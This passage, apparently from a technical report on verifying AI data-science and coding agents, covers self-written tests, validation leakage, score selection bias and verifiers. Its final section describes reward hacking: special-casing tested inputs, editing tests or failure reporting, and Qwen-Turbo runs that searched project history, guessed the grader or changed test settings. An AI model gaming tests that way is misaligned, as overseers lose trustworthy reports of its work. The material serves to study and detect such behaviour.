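The agent also lacks a sample known to be good. PrismaDV can safely discard a constraint that fails on its sample because the program ran correctly on that sample. If an agent used its own first output as the sample and that output were faulty, the last step would discard the constraints that had caught the fault.

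Even a perfect test of this kind would miss some wrong outputs, because data can work with the program that uses it and still fail to meet the assignment's requirements. If the agent fills missing ages with the mean when the instructions specify the median, the model trains equally well. If it reverses the survival labels in its submission, Kaggle's scoring program runs normally and returns a low score. A test that accepts any data the program can use would accept both outputs.

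Valid input doesn't guarantee correct output either. *ArrivalBench* (2026) tests data pipelines written by agents on batches that arrive over time. Some trials deliver data late or deliver the same data twice. A data unit test that inspected each batch separately could accept both copies, and the agent's code might then count the data twice. Five of the benchmark's six kinds of disturbance cause silent errors. The sixth, a change to the table's columns, crashes code that refers to a column before it exists.

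Writing the requirements before the code avoids the need for an existing program. In *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026), each step of a pipeline has a contract that declares the columns and types it passes on and whether a column may contain blanks. The system checks the real table against this contract before saving any results. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, a language model writes such a contract for each stage of a new task. The contract can list columns to add, keep or remove, limit their values, and specify whether the number of rows should rise, fall or stay the same. For the Titanic cleaning stage, it could require the agent to keep all 418 test passengers and the cabin column.

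These contracts can encode the assignment's requirements, including ones that no later program depends on. But the same kind of model writes both the contracts and the code. If the model misreads "median" as "mean" when writing a contract, that contract will accept the wrong ages and reject the right ones.

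## Letting a language model write or apply the checks

Grosnit and colleagues proposed filling the gaps in Agent K's tests by having the agent write extra tests for each competition. A language model can read the task's description, so it can test requirements that no general-purpose check covers, during the run and without waiting for a person. But it can misread the description, as it can when it writes a contract.

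### From a description to assertions

Suppose a bike-hire company asks an agent to "predict hourly hires". The training table has three columns of counts: `registered` for hires by members, `casual` for hires by visitors, and `total` for their sum. The agent has to save its forecasts in a column called `prediction`. A model could write and use checks for this task as follows:

1. The model lists what the description requires, such as a forecast for every hour, no negative forecasts, and forecasts that include all hires.
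2. It turns each requirement into an assertion.
3. The system runs the assertions on the agent's output.
4. If an assertion fails, the model decides whether the code or the assertion is wrong, and corrects it.

Two of the assertions might look like this:

```python
assert (output["prediction"] >= 0).all()
assert abs(output["prediction"].mean() / train["total"].mean() - 1) < 0.1
```

The second one requires the average forecast to be within 10% of the past average. It assumes that future hours resemble past ones, so a correct forecast for a fast-growing company could fail.

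*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) recommends writing a short list of rules and turning each one into a check. A model that doesn't know the intended behaviour tends to overlook cases it should test, and when it does test them, it may guess the wrong answer and reject correct code. A list of rules reduces both problems and takes roughly two extra model calls. This approach is a poor fit for tasks with no agreed specification, which probably include a lot of exploratory data analysis.

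*TestSuiteBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents write test suites from specifications. When a reference program fails a generated test, an investigator must run the program again, then decide whether the test is wrong or the specification is misleading or silent. To blame the test or call the specification misleading, the investigator must quote the relevant sentence of the specification word for word. The benchmark rejects quotations that don't match exactly.

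A coding agent has no reference program, so its own code could also be at fault. Requiring a quotation would still discourage the agent from inventing requirements, but the quoted text can be ambiguous. For example, an agent could quote "predict hourly hires" to support a test on either `total` or `registered`.

### When the code and the test share a mistake

Suppose the agent mistakes `registered` for the target column, which is `total`. It trains a model on `registered`, and its second assertion compares the forecasts with the average of that same column. Past hours average 150 hires by members and 40 by visitors, or 190 in total. The agent's forecasts average 148, which is within 10% of 150, so the assertion passes even though the forecasts leave out about a fifth of the hires.

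The test would also reject a correct program. If someone changed the code to predict `total`, the forecasts might average 188, which is 25% above 150. The assertion would fail, and the agent might change the code back.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) classifies this as a correlated failure, in which the program and its tests fail on the same inputs because both come from the same interpretation of the task. It can happen without any attempt to cheat. The paper also notes that even an agent that reads the task correctly may test only the behaviour it had in mind, so a later change could break something else without failing a test.

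### Self-written tests on short problems

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, examined whether models can repair their own code with tests they wrote themselves. Four models each wrote a program and ten tests per problem. If the program failed a test, the model revised the program, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the model learned only that its program was wrong. In another, it also saw the test's input, the expected output and the actual output. For comparison, the researchers repeated the process with reliable tests from the benchmark.

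The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems solved after two rounds, scored with an extended version of the benchmark that has many more tests.

| Model | First attempt | Reliable tests, with details | Own tests, verdict only | Own tests, with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 |
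| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 |

Every model did better with reliable tests and worse with tests it wrote itself. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so GPT-4o's drop with the verdict alone amounts to two problems, while Claude's drop with details amounts to 16. Adding details made the results worse because some of the expected outputs were wrong, and the models changed correct code to match them.

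About 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs on HumanEval were correct, but only 59% of its test suites had no wrong outputs. If errors were spread randomly across the tests, only about 34% of suites with ten tests would be free of them. The errors must therefore cluster in particular problems. This could happen if the model misread some descriptions, or if some problems were just harder.

These figures imply that at least 70% of the failures were false alarms, in which a correct program failed a faulty test suite. A correct program fails any suite that contains a wrong expected output, and 41% of GPT-4o's suites contained one. Only 12% of its first programs were wrong, so correct programs failed faulty suites on at least 29% of the problems, while wrong programs failed on at most 12%.

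This also helps explain why the results were better on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems. More than half of GPT-4o's first programs there were wrong, so a failed test was more likely to indicate a real fault. With the verdict alone, GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 49.1%. Claude's score did not change, and the other two models got slightly worse.

Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried removing the expected outputs. They gave the model a test input and the values of the program's variables at each stage of the run, and it had to judge whether the program was correct. This avoids the weakest part of the tests, since 91–98% of the generated inputs were valid while 77–90% of the outputs were correct. On LiveCodeBench, all four models improved after two rounds, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, or two to seven of the 450 problems.

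Earlier results had made tests written by the model itself look more useful. Reflexion, a system from 2023, used such tests for feedback but also checked the code against hidden, reliable tests before repairing it. Chen, Tao and colleagues argue that gains made with the help of hidden tests do not show how well a model can debug by itself.

All four models in the experiment date from 2024, and newer models probably write better tests. But they also write better code, which leaves fewer real faults to find. A failed test is now more trustworthy only if the error rate in tests has fallen faster than the error rate in code.

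### Agent-written tests in repository repair

An agent fixing a bug in a large codebase has more information to use, because it can run the project's existing tests and inspect how the program behaves. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied six models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and requests from Python projects. The models used a simple program that let them run shell commands and recommended testing edge cases.

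Writing more tests was not associated with solving more issues. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and created test files on 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created test files on 97.6%. This comparison can't show what the tests contributed, because the models differ in many other ways.

The experimenters therefore changed the instructions for four of the models. They asked two to write a new test file and told the other two not to.

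| Model | Instruction | Solved originally | Solved with the instruction | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

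None of the changes in solved issues was statistically significant. But the intervals are wide enough to include a loss of about six percentage points for Kimi or DeepSeek, so the experiment doesn't show that the tests were useless. Kimi used about half as many input tokens (pieces of text the model reads) when it was not supposed to write tests.

Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions. GPT-5.2 solved 27 issues that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved, and some of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs. The models also didn't always follow the instructions. Gemini went from no test file to having one on only 36.8% of the tasks, partly because it had already written tests on most of them.

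DeepSeek's results weakly suggest a larger loss from not writing tests. On the 373 tasks where it stopped writing test files, it failed 49 issues it had previously solved and solved 28 it had previously failed. However, DeepSeek had originally written tests more often in successful runs, so this group probably included more than its share of lucky successes, some of which would have failed on a second attempt anyway.

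The experiment also didn't remove all testing, because agents that wrote no new test files could still run the project's own tests or short commands. Much of what agents put in test files only displayed information, which helps only if the model reads it and notices a problem. On the issues it solved with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and five assertions.

### Making the tests more independent

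Many test generators read the finished code and treat its behaviour as correct. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) calls this a "circularity of error", because the tests match the code's logic even when it is wrong. The system in *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) runs this risk because it plans normal, boundary and exceptional cases from a summary of the function under test. If the function trains on `registered`, the summary may present that choice as a requirement.

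An agent that writes the tests before the code can avoid copying errors from the code, but it can still misread the problem description. The models in the self-debugging experiment wrote their tests from the descriptions, and 41–56% of their suites still contained a wrong output. *TDFlow* (2025) presents a system that avoids this problem by giving the agent tests that people wrote in advance. This is a good approach where such tests exist, but success with them is not evidence that an agent should trust its own tests.

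Another option is to have a separate model write the tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* warns that this helps only if the second model doesn't pick up the first one's misreading, for example by seeing its code or explanation. Even if they work separately, two copies of a model may make the same mistake because they had the same training.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar argument about a model that reviews another model's code. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share p of the faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The share that both miss is:

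p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, they both miss only 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 12%, and with a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches nothing new. Using a different model for the second reviewer should reduce the correlation but won't eliminate it. *Confident and Wrong*, for example, reports silent failures that GPT-5 and Llama 4 shared.

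*Consistency Meets Verification* instead filters the generated tests by comparing them with several candidate programs. Some filtering is necessary because only 35–51% of the tests that one model generated for BigCodeBench, a set of coding problems, were valid. But relying on agreement can favour a common mistake. If eight out of ten candidate programs wrongly predict hires by members, the filter is likely to keep a test that expects the same wrong result.

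A worked example from the user adds information that the model didn't produce. The bike-hire company could pick a past hour with 30 hires by members and 12 by visitors and specify that the target value for that hour is 42. The agent's code would use 30, so an assertion on that one row would catch the mistake. The hour needs to include hires by visitors, because otherwise `registered` and `total` would be equal and the wrong code would pass.

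The closest evidence that this would help is the gains from reliable tests in the self-debugging experiment. Those gains probably overstate the benefit of one or two examples, which cover fewer cases than a benchmark's tests. AlphaCodium, a 2024 system, first repairs code with the supplied tests, then uses tests that the model wrote.

### Properties that must hold for any input

A property-based test checks a condition that should hold for every valid input, instead of comparing one input with one expected output. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) gives the example that no database command built from a user's input should contain unescaped special characters.

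For the bike-hire task, one property is that adding ten hires by visitors to a past hour should raise that hour's target value by ten. Software could test this on thousands of randomly generated hours. Code that uses `registered` would fail every time, because the target it computes wouldn't change. But a model that counts only members' hires would have no reason to write this property. It could still require forecasts to be zero or more, but the wrong code would pass because that property doesn't depend on the choice of column.

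Property-based tests are therefore better at catching coding mistakes than misreadings of the task. There is good evidence that models can use them to find real bugs. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated two systems on ten programs, including databases, compilers and deep-learning libraries. Each system had to write the property, a generator of valid inputs, and a way to judge the result.

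The researchers filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated reports that others had filed after the models' training data ended. The programs' maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23. The other 71 may include both false alarms and bugs that nobody has confirmed yet, so these figures don't give an error rate for the tests. In the compilers and the PostgreSQL database, specialised tools that generate random inputs exercised more of the code than the better of the two systems did.

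Agents rarely write tests of this kind unless someone asks. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that over half of the assertions in agent-written test files required an exact value. Between 17% and 23% checked a property of a single result, such as whether it contained a certain key, and fewer than 10% checked a range, an approximate value or an expected error. Requiring an exact value is the strictest check when the model knows the right answer, but it causes a false alarm when the model guesses wrong.

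### DS-STAR's verifier

A model can also judge the work directly, without writing a test. The data-science agent DS-STAR (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) relies on a verifier of this kind, designed to judge more than whether the code runs.

The system first writes and runs a short script to describe each data file. Then it works in rounds:

1. A planner proposes one step, such as loading a file.
2. A coder writes a program for the plan so far, and the system runs it.
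3. The verifier reads the question, the plan, the code and the result, and judges whether the plan is sufficient to answer the question.
4. If the plan is insufficient, a router decides whether to add a step or go back to a faulty one.

All of these components are language models with different instructions. When the router finds a faulty step, the system deletes it and everything after it, and the planner writes a new step. Nam and colleagues chose to delete faulty steps rather than correct them because corrected steps often became too complicated and the router flagged them again.

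The loop ends when the verifier approves the plan or after 20 rounds, though *DS-STAR* (Yoon and Nam, 2025), Google's announcement of the system, gives a limit of ten. The system still delivers an answer if it reaches the limit, so the verifier may not have approved the plan behind a finished answer. *SciDataCopilot* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which a reviewer explains what is wrong with each plan until it approves one or the rounds run out. The paper calls the final plan "rigorously validated", but a plan that reached the limit would not have passed the review.

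DS-STAR beat the best competing agent on all three benchmarks used to test it on questions with definite answers. It scored 45.2% against 41.0% on the hard tasks of DABStep, 44.7% against 39.8% on KramaBench, and 38.5% against 37.0% on DA-Code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model DS-STAR used, solved only 12.7% of the hard DABStep tasks without an agent system and 22.5% with DA-Agent. DS-STAR cost an average of $0.23 per task, compared with $0.09 for DA-Agent, although that estimate comes from only ten tasks.

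### How much the verifier adds

These comparisons measure the whole system. Nam and colleagues also changed one component at a time and tested each version on DABStep, which has 72 easy and 378 hard tasks.

| Version | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full DS-STAR | 87.5% | 45.2% |
| No descriptions of the files | 75.0% | 27.0% |
| No verifier, with the whole plan written at once | 83.3% | 34.7% |
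| No router | 79.2% | 40.0% |
| Verifier sees only the question and the plan | 83.3% | 43.9% |
| Verifier uses Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model | 83.3% | 42.6% |

The version without a verifier solved 40 fewer hard tasks. It also wrote the whole plan at once, so it couldn't use each result to choose the next step. Either change could explain the drop. Testing a version that planned step by step for a fixed number of rounds, without a verifier, would help separate their effects.

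The last two rows suggest that the verifier adds little by finding mistakes in the code. DS-STAR solved only five fewer hard tasks when the verifier wasn't given the code or the result, and ten fewer when the much smaller model was the verifier. Nam and colleagues take this as evidence that the verifier is robust. But its main contribution could also be to keep the loop going until the plan has enough steps, which is much easier than detecting that a program filtered the wrong rows.

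The verifier also seems to approve many wrong answers. DS-STAR failed 207 of the 378 hard tasks, but hard tasks averaged only 5.6 rounds. If that average includes every hard task, fewer than a quarter could have reached the 20-round limit, so the verifier must have approved the plan in more than a hundred of the failed tasks. This fits the many silent errors that *Fail Loudly* found in DS-STAR's results.

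In the bike-hire example, DS-STAR's verifier could detect from the company's question that the plan uses only `registered`. But in the main experiments, the planner and the verifier were the same model, so if one misread "hourly hires", the other could too. The test with Llama doesn't show whether a different model would help, because Llama was also much weaker. A fairer test would use an equally capable model from another developer and count how many wrong plans each verifier approves.

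## Using a validation score as feedback

DS-STAR's verifier only has to decide whether a plan is good enough. In a competition, many of the programs an agent could write would pass every check, and the agent must identify which one predicts best.

Kaggle withholds the test answers, so the agent measures accuracy on part of the training data instead. It sets those rows aside, trains on the rest, and compares its predictions for the rows it set aside with their known answers to get a validation score. In five-fold cross-validation, a common version, the agent divides the training rows into five parts and trains five times, each time leaving out a different part and predicting its answers. It then averages the five scores.

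### Searching for a higher score

AIDE, the agent that Li and colleagues compared with AutoKaggle, uses validation scores to steer a search. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, describe its loop, which works roughly as follows:

1. A language model drafts several programs. Each one trains a model, prints its validation score and saves a submission.
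2. If a program crashes, the language model reads the error message and repairs it.
3. The search picks the working program with the highest score, and the language model makes one change to it, such as adding a feature.
4. The system runs and scores the new version, then returns to step 2 or 3.
5. When time runs out, the agent submits the program with the highest score.

This kind of search can help a lot. *AIDE* (2025) reports results for o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, on MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 Kaggle competitions. The model did well enough to earn a medal in 7.6% of attempts without AIDE and 36.4% with it.

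The rule for choosing which program to extend seems to matter less. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents and found that an agent that always built on its best result nearly matched the best one with a more elaborate tree search. But all these searches rely on the score, which can be wrong in several ways.

### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when information from the validation rows, especially their answers, gets into training. The score is then too high because the model was trained on part of what it is supposed to predict.

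Target encoding is an easy way to cause this by accident. It replaces each category with the average answer for that category, so that a model can use a column of text. Suppose an agent applies it to the Titanic ticket numbers and then sets aside 400 passengers for validation:

```python
# Wrong: the averages include the answers of the validation rows
train["ticket_rate"] = train.groupby("Ticket")["Survived"].transform("mean")
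fit, valid = train_test_split(train, test_size=400, random_state=0)
```

If a passenger has a ticket that nobody else shares, the average for that ticket is just the passenger's own label, 0 or 1. The model learns to copy the new column, so its predictions for these passengers look perfect. In the real test file, most such tickets are new and have no average, so the column is useless there. The code still runs, the table has no blanks and the submission is well formed, so checks for these things don't catch the problem.

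The repair is to split the data first and compute the averages from the training part alone:

```python
fit, valid = train_test_split(train, test_size=400, random_state=0)
rates = fit.groupby("Ticket")["Survived"].mean()
valid = valid.assign(
    ticket_rate=valid["Ticket"].map(rates).fillna(fit["Survived"].mean()))
```

This makes the validation score reliable. For the training part, the code should compute a separate `ticket_rate` column, with each passenger's average taken from other passengers. Otherwise the model will still learn to rely on a column that fails on new tickets, although the validation score will now show the problem.

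*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that searches the web for suitable models and then improves one block of code at a time. On the Spaceship Titanic competition, the agent built features from the target column, which the test file doesn't have. Validation accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8%, while test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. An agent that saw only the validation accuracy would have kept the change.

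Some leaks do more harm than others. In another example from *MLE-STAR*, the generated code joined the training and test tables and filled in missing ages with the median age from the combined data. This breaks the rule that test data should stay unseen, but it doesn't use the test answers and would probably change the median very little.

### Automatic leakage checks

MLE-STAR checks every program for leakage before running it. A language model first extracts the code that prepares the data, because reading a long script in full would be inefficient. A checker, also a language model, then looks for leakage in that code and rewrites the code if it finds any. In the median example, the corrected code computed its statistics from the training table and applied them to the test table.

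There is little evidence that this checker is reliable. The Spaceship Titanic figures come from one competition and show the harm leakage caused without the checker, not how reliably the checker catches it. The paper's main text has no figures for how many leaks the checker missed or how often it rewrote correct code. The checker could also miss a leak outside the extracted block, such as in the code that trains the model.

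*LeakageDetector* (2025) presents a plugin for the Python editor PyCharm that detects some kinds of leakage and helps programmers correct them.

A cruder check searches for suspicious words. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a scan for a different kind of leak, in which the agent can see files it should not. The scan searched the agent's files and run records for marker phrases and produced 348 hits across seven tasks. People read all the hits and found no real leaks. Agents had used the phrase "ground truth" for test cases they had made up themselves. The benchmark's developers had deliberately tuned the scan to flag too much, which is sensible if someone reads the hits, but as an automatic gate it would have blocked a lot of legitimate work.

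### The wrong metric or the wrong rows

A score can also be wrong because the agent's scoring code is wrong, as in the earlier House Prices example, where the code measured errors in dollars instead of logarithms. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case from a competition to predict which of two chatbots a person would prefer, or whether they would tie. The metric was log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

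The agent's code stored the outcomes as text, such as `winner_model_a`, but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches, so it returned 0.0, the best possible score, for any predictions. A search guided by this score would never replace the program.

A test that requires a score of zero for perfect predictions would pass this code. A better test would also give the function deliberately bad predictions and require a worse score. This comparison works for any task, as long as the test specifies whether higher or lower scores are better.

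The choice of validation rows can be wrong too. Suppose the bike-hire company wants forecasts for next month, but the agent picks its validation hours at random. If 11:00 on a Tuesday is in the validation set, 10:00 and 12:00 on the same day are probably in the training set, and the model can predict a value between theirs. It won't have those neighbouring hours when it forecasts next month. Validating on the last month of data instead would give a lower but more realistic score.

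### Why the best score is too high

Even a correct score on properly separated rows contains some luck. If a model's true accuracy is p and the validation set has n rows, the standard error of the score is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With a true accuracy of 80% and 400 rows, the standard error of a validation score is √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. A single score is equally likely to be too high or too low, so on average it is right.

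The highest of many scores isn't right on average, because choosing it favours lucky candidates. Suppose an agent writes 20 programs that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are independent. The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The expected score of the winner is therefore:

80 + 1.87 × 2 ≈ 83.7%

The agent would report an improvement of 3.7 points, but no program is better than any other. The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks as the validation set grows:

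| Equally good candidates | Expected best score, 400 rows | Expected best score, 4,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 82.3% | 80.7% |
| 20 | 83.7% | 81.2% |
| 100 | 85.0% | 81.6% |

The real effect is usually smaller because the agent tests every candidate on the same rows. If the 400 rows happen to include many passengers who are hard to predict, all 20 scores drop together, which gives no candidate an advantage. If the correlation between any two candidates' scores is ρ, the expected inflation becomes:

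1.87 × 2 × √(1 − ρ)

If the programs' results were independent, the winner would score about 83.7%, and any two programs would differ on whether they got the answer right for about 128 of the 400 passengers. With a correlation of 0.75, the winner would score about 81.9%, and two programs would differ on about 32 passengers. Programs that are one small change apart probably differ on even fewer.

Scoring every candidate on the same rows doesn't make the scores more accurate. If the 400 passengers are unusually easy to predict, every candidate will score too high, and comparing the candidates won't reveal the error.

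The calculation also assumes that the agent writes all its programs first and then picks one. In a real search, the agent builds on the winner, so it can add one lucky change after another. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from only 32 of them. It had results from six models and saw only its average error when it predicted each of them from the other five. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose slightly, from 3.90 to 4.00. One held-out model is a small test, but six models are also far too few to guide 34 rounds of selection.

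### Measuring the gap in machine-learning agents

Toledo and colleagues measured how much agents lose by relying on validation scores. They built a framework called AIRA-dojo, ran four agents on MLE-bench Lite with a 24-hour limit, and scored programs by five-fold cross-validation. They compared the normal procedure with two that use test scores, which a real competitor wouldn't have. In one, the agent searched by validation score but submitted the program with the best test score. In the other, it used test scores throughout.

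Using test scores only to choose the final program raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Using them throughout the search raised it by 9.4 to 16.6 points, depending on the agent. The better final choice accounted for all of that gain for two of the four agents, and more than 60% of it for the other two. The agents had often found a better program than the one they submitted.

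These figures overstate what a better selection method could gain, because test scores also depend partly on luck, and picking the highest one inflates the result in the same way. The same applies to the gain from a remedy that Toledo and colleagues suggest. They found that taking the best test result among the three programs with the highest validation scores added about 10 points, but an agent that can submit only one program has no way to know which of the three to choose.

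They also found that AIDE's validation results kept improving over the 24 hours while its test results levelled off and even fell slightly. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning the search had adapted to accidental features of the validation rows.

### Noise or overfitting

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later argued that the main cause was inconsistent scoring. In the earlier setup, each program could use its own split and report its own score, so an easy split or a bug could make a program rank first.

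In their new agent, AIRA2, a separate process computes every score, so the programs no longer score themselves. Before the search starts, the system splits the labelled data once: 80% for training, 10% for computing the scores that guide the search, and 10% only for choosing the final program. The agent never sees the labels for either of the smaller sets.

The researchers tested AIRA2 on 30 competitions, with three runs of each, and measured its average percentile on the human leaderboard.

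| Version | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Programs score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The difference is 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. Either way, the difference is large compared with the standard errors of about four points. With hidden scoring, the agent also kept improving for three days instead of levelling off.

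Choosing the final program on fresh rows made only a marginal difference. It should have helped noticeably if the agent had overfitted to the rows that guided its search, so this is good evidence that AIRA2 itself barely overfitted. It also suggests that the separate selection set contributed little. The experiment removed the fixed split, the hidden answers and the external scoring together, so it doesn't show which of these mattered most.

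Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, also found little overfitting in ordinary use. They gave Claude-based agents eight machine-learning tasks and withheld the validation data, so the agents could only submit a model and receive feedback. In one version, the feedback was a single bit indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. The agents did at least as well with this bit as with full numerical scores.

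Single-bit feedback also allows a guarantee. If the agent makes at most T submissions, the feedback up to the j-th improvement can follow only so many patterns, because all that varies is when the improvements happened. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the number of patterns is:

N = C(T − 1, j − 1)

where C counts the ways to choose j − 1 positions from T − 1. With n validation rows, the score is within the following distance of the true accuracy, except with a small probability δ:

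√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

With 50 submissions, up to seven improvements and 5,000 validation rows, Bertran and colleagues get a margin of 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 400 rows, the same formula would give margins of about 8 and 17 points, too wide to be of much use.

The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score above all else. In 38 of the 102 models that set a new best score, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. So the low overfitting elsewhere depended on the agents' restricted access, their neutral instructions, or both. The size of the validation sets, which had at least 5,000 examples, probably also helped. *GeNeX* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce this kind of overfitting, lists small validation sets, frequent checks and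 aggressive selection as the main risks.

### Results with newer models

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) report the most recent measurements in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. They ran several search methods with the model GLM 5.2 on 29 Kaggle competitions, for 24 hours each. For each method, they compared the program that had the best agent-reported validation score with the program that did best on the test set.

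| Search method | Percentile of the chosen program | Percentile of the best program | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Always extend the latest program | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Always extend the highest-scoring program | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Balance high scores against less-explored programs | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

Independent attempts produced programs almost as good as those from one long session, but choosing among them worked much less well. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest this is because each independent attempt has its own validation split, so scores aren't comparable across attempts, while a single session reuses the same split. They haven't tested this hypothesis.

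They also tried three ways to reduce the gap for independent attempts with a 12-hour limit. Starting every attempt from one shared program with a fixed split cut the gap from 5.4 points to 2.0, but mostly because the best program got worse. The chosen program also got slightly worse, dropping from the 63rd percentile to the 61st. Strict instructions about validation cut the gap to 3.8, and a hidden validation set cut it to 4.5. The researchers caution that the experiment is too small for strong conclusions.

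A hidden set helped little here, which is surprising because AIRA2 seemed to gain so much from hidden scoring. One likely reason is that the score only determines the final choice among independent attempts, while AIRA2 also uses it to decide which programs to extend, so a false score can misdirect days of work. The models also differ, and newer ones may write more reliable scoring code. The small gap for one long session suggests that a capable agent can sometimes manage its own validation well.

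### Setting up a score worth trusting

The person who sets up the loop should fix the data split before the agent starts and compute the scores outside the agent's reach. This prevents easy splits and most scoring bugs, and makes the candidates comparable, but it leaves less data for training. On the Titanic dataset, AIRA2's proportions would leave about 89 passengers in each of the smaller sets, and an 80% score on a set that size has a standard error of more than four percentage points.

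Repeated splits are better for a table that small. Five-fold cross-validation uses all 891 passengers for validation, which lowers the standard error to roughly 1.3 points. Repeating it with different random divisions and averaging the results makes the score depend less on any one division, although it can't make up for having only 891 passengers. Every candidate should be scored on the same divisions. Repetition takes more computing time, since five folds repeated three times means training each model 15 times.

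Anyone who wants to report how good the final model is also needs a set of data that played no part in choosing it, much as software teams keep some tests hidden from the agent. This set works properly only once, because if the agent goes back to improve the model after a disappointing score, the set becomes another validation set. For the bike-hire company, the simplest solution is to hold back the latest month of hires and replace it when a newer month is complete.

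Checking for leakage before believing a score makes sense, especially after a sudden jump. One test that works for many tasks is to shuffle the answers in the training file and rerun the whole program. Shuffled Titanic answers are unpredictable, so accuracy should fall to about 62%, the share of passengers who died. With the faulty ticket code, accuracy would stay far higher, because the averages would still reveal the shuffled answers.

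Shuffling the target doesn't detect a leak from another column. A bike-hire model that predicts `total` from `registered` and `casual` only has to add them up, but shuffling `total` breaks that link, so the score collapses just as it would without a leak. Requiring the training and test tables to have the same columns would catch this leak, because nobody knows those counts in advance and the test table would lack them.

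Bertran and colleagues offer a test that takes more compute. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, but no validation data or code. Gains from exploiting the validation set disappeared, while legitimate results mostly remained. The test identified every model that had exploited the validation set and wrongly flagged about 9% of those that had not. It requires at least one more training run, so it is best kept for the program that the agent is about to submit.

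## Detecting and preventing passes obtained without doing the task

Agents can exploit tests as well as validation data. Reward hacking means getting a high score or a pass without doing the intended task. Many false passes are accidents, but an agent that revises its code until the tests pass will keep whatever code passes, and the easiest way to pass may not be to do the task.

### Overfitting, special-casing and interference

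The earlier unit test supplies the ages 20, 30 and 70 and one blank, and requires the function to fill the blank with the median, 30. Suppose the agent's function sorts the known ages and takes the middle one, but can't handle an even number of ages. The agent made an honest attempt but overfitted by stopping when the visible test passed.

The function might instead check whether the ages are 20, 30 and 70 and, if so, return 30. This special-casing makes the function useless for any other ages. Or the agent might use interference, leaving a faulty function alone and changing the answer that the test expects or how the testing program reports failures.

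Overfitting and special-casing can be hard to tell apart, because they differ in what the agent was trying to do. Code that mentions the three tested ages is almost certainly special-casing, but a separate branch for short lists could be either. Edits to the tests are easier to detect, because anyone can compare the files before and after the run.

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) counted suspicious behaviour by its model Qwen-Turbo on software tasks built from real changes to GitHub projects. An automated review sorted the behaviour into seven classes. The model passed the tests in 60.0% of all runs.

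| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Choosing changes by guessing how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing the test settings or environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up information about the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
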